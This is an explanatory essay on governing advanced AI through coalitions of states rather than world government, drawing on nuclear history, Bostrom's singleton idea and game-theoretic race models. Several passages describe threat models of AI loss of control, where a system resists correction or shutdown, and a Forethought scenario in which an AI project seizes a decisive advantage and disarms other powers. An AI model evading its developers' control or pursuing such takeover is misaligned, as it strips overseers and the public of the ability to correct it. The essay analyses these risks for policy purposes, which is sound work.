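# Coalitions of the willing as an alternative to world government for governing advanced AI

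## What a coalition of the willing is

A coalition of the willing is a group of states that choose to act together on a problem without waiting for universal agreement. The phrase comes from debates about peacekeeping and war. Some governments, researchers and AI companies now propose the same arrangement for advanced AI, meaning the most capable systems in use today and any stronger ones that follow. The members would have no authority above them. Broadly, they would agree on common rules, apply them to the companies on their own territory, and use their influence in trade and technology to get other states to join.

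A coalition of the willing falls between separate national laws and world government. With separate national laws, each state regulates AI without regard to its neighbours. In a coalition, several states follow the same rules and the rest do as they please. A universal treaty offers the same rules to every state, but any state may refuse to sign, and enforcement is left to the states that did. Only a world government could make rules for all states and enforce them against any state. A coalition covers fewer states than a universal treaty, but it may be much stricter. For example, three states that let inspectors into each other's data centres would bind themselves more tightly than 190 states that sign a statement of principles.

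Within roughly six weeks in the summer of 2026, the G7 group of rich democracies brought AI executives into its leaders' meeting in Évian, France, and the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Wide agreement has been hard to reach even when little is at stake. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reported that officials from 85 countries met in Spain in February 2026 to discuss AI in warfare, but the United States and China declined to sign a non-binding declaration.

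*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a research paper from the London think tank Chatham House, concludes that a durable global system may emerge only in response to a crisis, partly because the United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and so has no incentive to constrain them. This is a reason not to wait for a universal treaty, but it is also a reason to doubt that the United States, the most important state, will join a coalition.

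### From peacekeeping to Ukraine

Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist at MIT, proposed in 1971 that coalitions of willing nations support peacekeeping goals endorsed by the UN. The phrase first described a way to carry out UN decisions, but by 1994 it also described a fallback for when the UN failed to decide. That year, Bill Clinton was seeking sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear programme, and an interviewer asked whether the United States should act alone if China and Russia withheld support. Clinton said it would consider a coalition of as many nations as would observe the sanctions (*Interview With Sam Donaldson of ABC News*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994). He told another interviewer that he preferred UN action (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994). The Australian-led force that entered East Timor in 1999 was also called a coalition of the willing and had a UN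 mandate, so such coalitions commonly lack a mandate but don't have to.

The Iraq War made the phrase "coalition of the willing" famous. In November 2002, George W. Bush said that the United States would lead a coalition of the willing if Saddam Hussein refused to disarm, and that other nations could choose whether to take part (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2002). The UN Security Council never authorised the invasion. A week after it began, the White House's *Who are the current coalition members?* (2003) put the coalition at 49 countries with about 1.23 billion people and a combined GDP of some $22 trillion. Their contributions ranged from combat troops to "political support".

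Ivo Daalder, a foreign policy scholar and critic of the administration's diplomacy, instead measured the coalition by the combat forces its members sent. In *The Coalition That Isn't* (Daalder 2003), he found only three contributors besides the United States and Britain: Australia with 2,000 troops, Poland with 200 and a refuelling ship, and Denmark with a submarine and a naval escort. These three countries supplied less than one percent of the troops in the region. In the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had authorised, 32 countries joined the United States in combat with 160,000 troops, and foreign governments paid all but $7 billion of the American costs. The news site Space War reported in 2003 that the coalition list was so loose that some governments disavowed their place on it while others demanded one.

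In March 2025, Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, adopted the term for countries ready to guarantee a future peace in Ukraine, possibly with troops. He said that not every nation would feel able to contribute, but that this was no reason for the others to sit back (OPB, *UK prime minister unveils steps toward a Ukraine peace deal*, 2025). A minister in his government said that countries had to step forward themselves and could not be "dragooned" (City AM, *Countries cannot be 'dragooned' into coalition of the willing, says McFadden*).

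By November 2026 the group had more than 30 members. The German government's *Joint Statement* (2026), published after a meeting in Berlin, sets out plans for a force contributed by "willing nations", with American support, as one of the guarantees that would follow a ceasefire. European officials worried that the effort relied on Britain, France and Germany at a time when their political authority had weakened. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Europe fears Trump-Putin deal on Ukraine could undermine Coalition of the Willing* (2026) also reports concern that a deal between Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin could make the coalition irrelevant.

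In AI proposals, as in these earlier coalitions, membership is voluntary, no universal body has to approve, and a few states end up doing most of the work. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence of strength. A sceptic would judge an AI coalition by its members' share of the world's AI industry, as Daalder did with troops.

An AI coalition differs from a military one in an important way, though, because it has to act on its own members, whose companies are the ones that need rules. A military coalition acts mostly on outsiders, so Palau could put its name to the Iraq war without giving up much. The states that matter most to an AI coalition would take on burdens as soon as they joined.

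### The harms that cross borders

Much of the case for international action concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, which nobody has built. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty against building it too soon. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They warn of human extinction, misuse by malicious actors, and instability between states.

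The extinction worry rests on loss of control, in which an AI system pursues ends that its makers did not intend and they cannot correct it or shut it down. Borders offer little protection, since software travels over networks and a system able to overpower one country could probably overpower its neighbours. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that assessment, and also that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited evidence that hackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions in November. Misuse of this kind is a more ordinary harm, but it also crosses borders easily, because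 attackers anywhere can use a model that one country releases carelessly.

A government that believes its rival is close to a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overpower or dictate to everyone else, might attack or sabotage the rival's project while it still can. War could start this way without any malfunction or crime. Even when it doesn't lead to war, the same fear contributes to an AI race, in which states or companies cut back on safety or rush their work because they think somebody else will get there first.

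The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks, even as they fight over chips and supply chains. Agreement on the risks still leaves them far from agreeing on who should stop the activities that create them.

### Who holds the capacity

The sceptic's measure, a coalition's share of the AI industry, depends heavily on whether the United States joins. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute (the processing power used to train and run AI), China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which argues for a joint AI project among mid-sized powers. On those figures, a coalition of every state except the United States and China would hold about 10% of the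 total. A coalition that included the United States but not China could hold up to 85%.

Money is even more concentrated. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites an estimate that private AI investment in 2025 was nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. It also forecasts that five American technology companies will make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. Finished models are less concentrated. South Korea's science ministry, using a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI, credits the United States with 59 in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with eight. China therefore has a fifth of American compute but about three-fifths as many notable models, and how much a coalition loses by excluding China depends on which measure one thinks matters.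 Compute is probably the better guide to who can train the very largest systems, but the model count shows that a state with less compute isn't necessarily far behind.

The leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, but chip production is more spread out. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that American firms design, and Brookings notes that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply machinery, materials and memory that the American industry depends on. These are middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI. They have some bargaining power, but they cannot govern advanced AI alone. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) therefore advises that Britain, which wants to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails, needs the support of both the United States and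 China.

### Free riders and how to keep them paying

A state that fears AI and has the means to act may still prefer to leave the work to others, because protection from runaway AI is a public good. Once it exists, everyone benefits, and nobody can exclude the states that did not contribute. A state that benefits without contributing is called a free rider.

Invented numbers can illustrate the temptation to let others act. Suppose ten states are each considering a safety measure that puts a burden of 3 on the state taking it and makes each of the ten, itself included, safer by 1. If all ten act, each gains 10 in safety, loses 3, and is 7 better off. If one state drops out while the other nine continue, it gains 9 and loses nothing, so it does better by dropping out. The other states have the same incentive, and if they all follow it, nobody acts and nobody gains.

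One remedy is a members-only benefit, such as access to chips or models, that the coalition can withhold from outsiders. In the example, a state that quits saves 3 and loses 1 in safety, for a net gain of 2. If membership brings a benefit worth more than 2, the state does better by staying. The agreement is then self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it even though no higher authority can compel it to.

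The benefit has to be something the coalition can withhold, and access to AI models seems to qualify. According to Brookings, an American export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the controls ended. Withholding access only from outsiders is evidently harder than withholding it from everyone.

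The arithmetic also assumes that each state that joins adds to safety, which may not be true for the worst dangers. If one careless developer anywhere can create a system that nobody controls, care in nine states out of ten may reduce the danger very little. Safety then depends on the holdout, a state that stays outside the coalition although its participation matters. How much a holdout matters depends heavily on the coalition's goal.

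### Common standards and agreed limits

Proposals for AI coalitions tend not to distinguish between two aims. One is to set common safety standards for how companies test their models, what they report, and whom they allow to use them. The other is to limit development by having members agree to slow or halt work they could otherwise pursue.

PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a coalition of the first kind at a closed-door lunch during the G7 summit in June 2026. The United States would lead it, and it would work on rules and standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested cooperation on trade in chips and on structured access to the most capable models, in which a developer controls who may use a model and for what, according to a source who spoke to CNBC. The coalition would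 exclude China. MIRI's draft treaty is of the second kind. It would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, and it depends on China, which would lead the coalition with the United States.

These coalitions differ in membership because they differ in aim. A member that adopts a testing standard keeps developing AI. It pays for the tests and accepts some delay, but its citizens get safer products whether or not anyone else follows. A member that accepts a limit gives up wealth and perhaps military strength, and if a capable holdout carries on, the member may lose its lead without becoming any safer. It will therefore want the other serious contenders in from the start. It will also want strong verification, the methods by which states check that others are keeping an agreement, because a secret training project would damage a halt far more than a skipped test damages a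 standard. The commitment is also long, and MIRI thinks its agreement might have to last for decades.

To explain why rivals would accept such terms, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) cites another set of military precedents, alliances that enemies formed against a worse enemy. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, embraced the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. The Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP at the peak, and MIRI expects a halt to cost far less. The essay concedes that critics could object that AI, unlike an invading army, is neither a clear nor an external threat. That seems to me the serious objection, because the essay's own scenario assumes that either Washington or Beijing is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that the other is worried enough to pause. GCSP detects much less agreement than that.

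Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that if advanced AI carries risks on the scale Amodei describes, governance must extend beyond one democratic bloc. Defenders of the narrower plan can reply that most of the compute is already inside that bloc, and that its members can regulate their own companies without trusting a rival. This reply is fairly convincing for misuse of American models, but much less so for a race with China.

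In practice the two aims can overlap. In September 2026 more than 70 British legislators asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, but the government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In November Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). This sounds like a standard, but a coalition could make it binding by barring companies from building a system until they had shown that people could control it. If the AI Security Institute is right that no such proof exists for more powerful systems, the rule would stop their development until somebody found one, which is close to what MIRI wants. The effect of a control requirement therefore depends heavily on whether a company that fails the test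 has to stop or only has to report the result, and proposals often don't specify which.

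## What a world government would do and what can be done without one

A rule that requires companies to stop work needs someone to enforce it, even against a powerful state that wants to continue. In 1946 the United States proposed a world authority to enforce rules on the atomic bomb. That plan is still the main precedent for handing control of a technology to a body above states.

### The Baruch Plan

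Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June 1946. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and inspect and license the rest. It alone could research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought only the best-informed body in the field would recognise misuse. The monopoly would also simplify inspection, because any dangerous plant run by anyone else would be a violation and inspectors would not have to work out what its owners intended.

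Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto punishment. Baruch wanted no state to be able to veto the punishment of violators, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic bombs first and destroy existing ones within three months, each state would set penalties in its own law, and the veto would stay (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). In December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union still had its veto in the Security Council,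 according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan. The plan required an early survey of Soviet resources but let the Americans keep their bombs until late in the process. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb. Support was also weak on both sides. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, and Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

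*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, reports the lesson that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. This lesson applies directly to proposals for an American-led AI coalition that excludes China. AI also differs from the bomb in ways that mostly make a Baruch-style authority harder to create. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop AI, that it already has great economic value, and that it is harder for states to check on. A nuclear power also gains little from more warheads once it can retaliate after any attack, but nobody has found a comparable point at which more AI stops being useful.

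The dispute over the veto may have mattered less than it seemed. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, whatever the voting rule. Baruch's speech proposed no army for the Authority, so even this world authority would have needed a coalition of states willing to fight the Soviet Union if it had broken the rules.

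### Bostrom's case for a single authority

The general idea behind Baruch's plan is what Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it controls major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would be one kind of singleton, and an unchallengeable superintelligent machine would be another. A moral code with no ruler might also be one, if its followers favoured one another strongly enough that everyone else found it worthwhile to adopt it. A coalition of the willing could in principle become a singleton in the same way, if it were a self-enforcing agreement that every state eventually joined.

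Bostrom wants a good singleton because it could solve coordination problems like the one free riders create. His first example is arms races, and he also mentions a state that gains a decisive advantage through superintelligence and uses it against the rest of humanity.

Bostrom made a more urgent version of the case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and some grey ones, which are harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no ball can be put back. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition".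 He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade.

Three features define this condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes. No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when their vital security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

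To show why the first gap matters, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, or over 8,000 people today. Stopping all of them would take something like constant surveillance of everybody. He describes a compulsory tag with cameras and microphones, and calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP.

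Watching citizens does little good if the danger comes from governments. If a weapon gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first, as Bostrom thinks AI might, each government has a reason to attack, and only an authority above them can reliably remove that reason. Some dangers would require both surveillance and a higher authority. If one person could release a pathogen that kills billions, every state would have to police its population, and a single state that refused on grounds of privacy would endanger all the others.

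Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. Even if it is true, it supports the need for a capacity to settle the very worst coordination problems, which is not quite a need for world government. That capacity need not extend to anything else, and he grants that one sufficiently dominant superpower could in theory provide it.

The nuclear record offers evidence both for and against the need for a world government. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, even without a world authority, and Bostrom credits this partly to treaties and efforts against proliferation. Yet the world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads, and decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. Partial arrangements evidently did better at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons than at restraining the United States and the Soviet Union. This is discouraging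 for AI, because the leaders in AI would be the first to build superintelligence.

### How an AI project could become a government

Baruch needed other states to consent, but *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes a scenario in which an AI project needs no one else's consent. The scenario starts with the project building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

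1. The developers can make the AI pursue the aims they choose, so they have to choose whose authority it accepts when its written principles are unclear or need to change. The obvious choice is the project's governing board.
2. The AI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence. Forethought calls this an intelligence explosion.
3. If other actors do not check it quickly, the project gains a decisive advantage. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.
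4. From then on, other people have power only if the project decides to hand it back.

The project would then be a world government in practice, although no state had agreed to one. Any of these steps could fail. The developers may lose control of the AI, or bottlenecks may slow progress enough for competitors to catch up. Forethought says that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be, and it argues only that the evidence cannot rule out the extreme case.

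Who runs the project also affects how easily others can check its power. A government can seize a company that becomes too powerful. If a single government runs the project, other states can threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until it shares the model. A consortium of governments is the hardest to check, because it has fewer potential enemies and may contain the whole chip supply chain. A multinational project is therefore the most likely to end up ruling everyone, even though it sounds like the most cooperative arrangement.

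Forethought still prefers a consortium, since the other members could resist if one of them turned authoritarian. It would limit membership to democracies and make the arrangement temporary, with a binding commitment to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Countries would have fixed shares of the vote, so that none could seize power by creating digital citizens. The shares would also be weighted by size, because with one vote per country, about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States.

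The argument for leaving out other countries is less convincing. Forethought reasons that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including all 8 billion people adds only about one more. But the second step looks small only when counted in factors of ten. Counted in people, it is far larger than the first, because it brings in more than 7 billion. Forethought's better argument is that the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power to a global democracy and might act alone. Forethought holds all of these recommendations weakly, as features that become more desirable if the scenario is a real possibility.

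### Tyranny, error and the refusal of states

The main objection to a singleton, which Bostrom himself raises, is that everyone would depend on a single authority. When a state goes bad today, some of its people can emigrate, other states may intervene, and better-run societies give reformers a model. None of this would help under a bad world government, and surveillance might make such a regime permanent. Honest mistakes would also be harder to correct. If a world regulator banned a harmless line of medical research, no other country could continue it and show that the ban was wrong.

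One reply is that a singleton could contain many independent groups, as a liberal democracy does, and that a good one might deliberately maintain different kinds of society. Another, from Bostrom's later paper, is that a surveillance system could require permission from several independent parties before it operates. He adds that building a careful system in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built hastily in a crisis. The first reply is weak because the variety would last only as long as the rulers allowed it, and the worry is that the rulers will be bad. Requiring independent permission protects better, but it does so by restoring separate powers that can block one another, which makes the world government more like a coalition.

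The other big objection to a world government is that states will not agree to it. Time magazine attributed the Soviet refusal in 1946 to fear for sovereignty under "any semblance of world government". *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, interprets this as a sign that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit.

Zaidi and Dafoe find that proposals which normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed, as happened in Washington in 1946. They also find that such support can be fleeting and cynical. Bostrom notes that holdouts and domestic opposition can delay agreement for decades, while states may have little time to act once they see a danger clearly. Waiting for a shock to create a world government is therefore a poor plan, even for people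 who want one.

### Dividing up the work

States can do much of a government's work together without merging. To govern advanced AI, they would have to make rules, monitor compliance, enforce the rules, settle disputes and distribute the gains. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the field further into eight functions, including safety research and control of inputs such as compute, and assigns them to four institutions. States can act by treaty, by passing similar national laws, or through several bodies whose work overlaps. Political scientists call this last arrangement a regime complex, and no institution in it has authority over the others. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI governance will take this form. Climate policy already works this way, with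 separate treaties, scientific panels, funds and groups of cities.

**Making rules.** Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine a framework convention, in which states sign a treaty of general obligations and add the details later through protocols. This suits a technology that changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, but a state can sign the treaty and stay out of the more demanding protocols. National legislatures could instead adopt the same testing requirements without a treaty, though each could repeal them without consulting the others. Overlapping bodies could also divide the work, with a technical organisation writing the tests and a group such as the G7 agreeing on a code of conduct that refers to them. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, warn that separately written national rules tend to conflict when a technology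 crosses borders, and they favour one lead international agency, new or adapted from an existing body.

**Monitoring.** A treaty can give foreign inspectors a right of entry. Under parallel laws, each state audits its own companies and shares what it finds. This is quicker to arrange, but it requires governments to expose their most prized companies to scrutiny. The work can also be split between one body that tracks chips and another that tests models. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring between geopolitical rivals to be very difficult under any arrangement.

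**Enforcing.** National law is strongest here, because states have police, courts and customs officers and international bodies mostly do not. It can also constrain outsiders, as when the United States, Japan and the Netherlands each use their own export controls to keep certain chips and chipmaking equipment from China. A treaty can authorise penalties, but its members have to impose them. Overlapping bodies can share enforcement. For instance, one group of states could restrict chips while a development bank makes its loans conditional on following safety rules.

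**Settling disputes.** States can name a court or arbitrators in a treaty. Erdélyi and Goldsmith, following earlier legal scholars, count letting a third party interpret the rules as one mark of "hard" law, along with precision and binding obligation. National courts can decide cases between a regulator and a company, but no great power would let a rival's judges rule on its own conduct. If several bodies can hear a complaint, each side will look for the one most likely to rule in its favor. Carnegie lists this practice, known as forum shopping, among the drawbacks of regime complexes.

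**Distributing gains.** A world government could tax those who gain most from AI. States acting together can promise by treaty to share revenue or access to models, each pay for sharing from its own budget, or set up a joint fund. Ho and colleagues suggest a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, modelled on Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries. The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* identifies the continued enforcement of benefit-sharing promises as a likely obstacle to AI agreements. A state that has given up its own AI programme in return for such a promise has little to bargain with if the others stop sharing.

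According to Carnegie, dividing the work lets states make progress on several problems at once, choose different members for each, and begin before anyone has ratified a treaty. Some lawyers would rather give the tasks to a single organisation. A 2026 post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, discusses a Chinese proposal of July 2025 and argues for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that would harmonise standards and monitor compliance. A 2026 opinion piece carried by Singapore Law Watch recommends starting with committed states, but accepts that the United States and China will be indispensable in the long run.

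### Intercepting weapons without a treaty organisation

The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) shows how much states can do under existing law. George W. Bush announced it on 31 May 2003 to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with missiles and related materials. Eleven states agreed on its principles that September. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, the initiative has no secretariat and creates no new legal framework. The Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance* adds that the principles are non-binding, that any state can join by endorsing them, and that an informal group of 21 members plans its exercises.

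Suppose a freighter is carrying centrifuge parts to a state with a secret nuclear programme. Under the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Statement of Interdiction Principles*, a member that learns of the cargo shares the intelligence quickly. If the ship calls at a member's port, officials there inspect it and seize the parts, as far as their national law permits. If it is at sea under a member's flag, that member can board it or let another state do so, though members have promised only to "seriously consider" giving consent. If the parts go by air, members can refuse the plane passage or require it to land for inspection. But if the ship stays out of members' waters and flies the flag of a non-member that withholds consent, the initiative gives no state a new right to stop it.

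The Congressional Research Service counted 105 countries in the Proliferation Security Initiative in June 2018, while noting that the extent of their participation might vary widely. AIDN, an Australian defence industry network, has since put the number at 116. The initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) does not include China.

Of the five tasks, the PSI handles enforcement and some of the monitoring. The members involved in an operation decide for themselves who counts as a proliferator, and no court reviews the decision. Earlier treaties had already set most of the rules. A coalition for AI would lack this foundation, because states have no comparable agreement on which AI systems nobody should have. Also, customs officers can find a crate of chips, but a finished model is a file that anyone can send over a network. The PSI is therefore a good precedent for controlling compute but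 a poor one for controlling existing models.

### When a coalition can coerce everyone

Without a central authority, nobody has the job of noticing what the separate bodies have missed. Carnegie warns of gaps, duplicated work and governments that are hard to hold to account. States also lose a guarantee. Baruch told the Commission that a country must have "more than words to reassure it" before it gives up a winning weapon, and a coalition can offer only its members' word and their continuing interest in keeping it. How much this matters depends on who might cheat. A world authority could protect a small state fairly well against another small state, but the veto dispute showed that it might have had little to offer against a great power beyond its members' willingness to fight.

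A coalition might make up for this by growing strong enough to coerce every outsider, through trade, technology or force. To be a world government, it would first have to be able to coerce its own members too. A coalition led by the United States that could stop everyone except the United States from training a dangerous model would be closer to an empire. If the coalition could restrain even its strongest member, it would amount to a world government for AI, whatever it called itself. It would still fall short of Bostrom's singleton, which also controls such things as taxation and territory.

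They might become a world government, even without intending to, if they used their position to build superintelligence on everyone's behalf. By Forethought's reasoning, the system could give them the means to control everything else. The coalition proposed by Scher and colleagues would instead halt dangerous work and let people keep using current, safe applications. Its power would still come from its members' economies and armies, and would shrink if they left. A coalition that limits AI can therefore coerce a great deal without becoming a general world government.

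Outsiders might find either kind of coalition harder to accept than a world government, because a democratic world government would give them a vote. Forethought would offer them large benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty, but is reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation in 1946, wrote that any international body controlling atomic energy would in reality probably be American. China could say the same of an American-led AI coalition, and with better reason, since Baruch had at least invited the Soviet Union to join.

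## Why restraint can leave every racing state better off

A rival such as China has little reason to join a coalition it distrusts unless it expects to do better inside than by racing. It may do better inside if racing raises the chance of a disaster that destroys the prize for everyone. The rivals then have a common interest in lowering that chance, and each may prefer an agreed share of a safer outcome to a gamble on all of it. Unlike a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, this situation is positive-sum, meaning that the two sides can increase the total they have to divide by cooperating.

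### Sharing a safer prize

Suppose two equally matched states are racing to build superintelligence, and their haste creates a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins both (all the numbers here are invented). If they avoid disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and the loser gets 0. If they don't, both get 0. Each state has a 35% chance of winning safely, so racing is worth 0.35 to it. If they instead slow down, which cuts the risk to 5%, and agree to split the prize evenly, each has a 95% chance of getting half, which is worth 0.475. Both are about a third better off, although neither can win outright.

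A state that strongly expects to win a race will want more than half the benefits of restraint. Suppose one side has an 80% chance of winning, and racing is worth 0.56 to it and 0.14 to its rival, while restraint is worth 0.95 in total. The favourite needs at least 59% of the benefits to prefer restraint (0.56 divided by 0.95), and the underdog needs at least 15%. Any deal that gives the favourite between 59% and 85% therefore leaves both better off than racing.

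Making one side stronger moves this range but leaves it about 26 percentage points wide, because the width depends only on how much risk restraint removes. A large American lead would therefore make a deal with China lopsided but not impossible. The weaker side might still refuse it. The Soviet Union had reasons to fear the Baruch Plan that had nothing to do with expected values, and a government may reject terms it finds humiliating even when accepting them has the higher expected value.

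### When cheating pays

Two states can both gain from a deal and still break it. If one keeps its word while the other keeps racing in secret, the lone racer will win unless there is a disaster. At a 30% risk of disaster, its expected payoff is 0.70, while the state that kept its word gets nothing. The table shows the expected payoff for one of the two equal states in each case, at two levels of risk.

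| | Racing carries 30% risk | Racing carries 60% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both states restrain | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Both states race | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| It races and its rival restrains | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| It restrains and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

At 30% risk, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival holds back, a state gets 0.70 by racing and 0.475 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 0.35 by racing and nothing by holding back. Both therefore race and get 0.35 each, less than the 0.475 each would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is not enough, because each state would break its promise even if it were sure the other would keep theirs.

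At 60% risk the lone racer expects only 0.40, less than it would get by restraining alongside its rival. The game is now a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to chase a hare alone. A state restrains if it trusts the other to do the same, and otherwise races. On these numbers, it must think its rival is at least 73% likely to hold back before it will restrain. If racing carried a 90% risk, 12% would be enough.

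One game changes to the other when the risk reaches about 53%, which is higher than most people would estimate. But the example assumes that half the benefits are worth half as much as all of them, and for many purposes they are worth more. A country that has cured its main diseases and doubled its income gains less from the next doubling. If value rises with the square root of the share, half the benefits are worth 0.71, and restraint is worth 0.67 to each side. Cheating then stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 33%. Even at 30%, the gain from cheating falls from 0.225 to about 0.03. The square-root assumption is reasonable for wealth but poor for military power, where having slightly more than a rival may matter more than everything a state had before.

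### Models of the race

The worked example fixes the danger in advance, but in a real race the danger depends on how much care the competitors take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how they choose that level of care. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

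A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and the other teams each get 1 minus their enmity towards it. A disaster gives every team 0. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it does not mind which team succeeds.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times its enmity. If the team wins, the cut also makes disaster more likely by the same amount, so the expected loss is that amount divided by n. The expected gain and loss are equal when safety equals µ divided by the product of enmity and n. If this is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

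When µ is 2, the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as abandoning all precautions. Their formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
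| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

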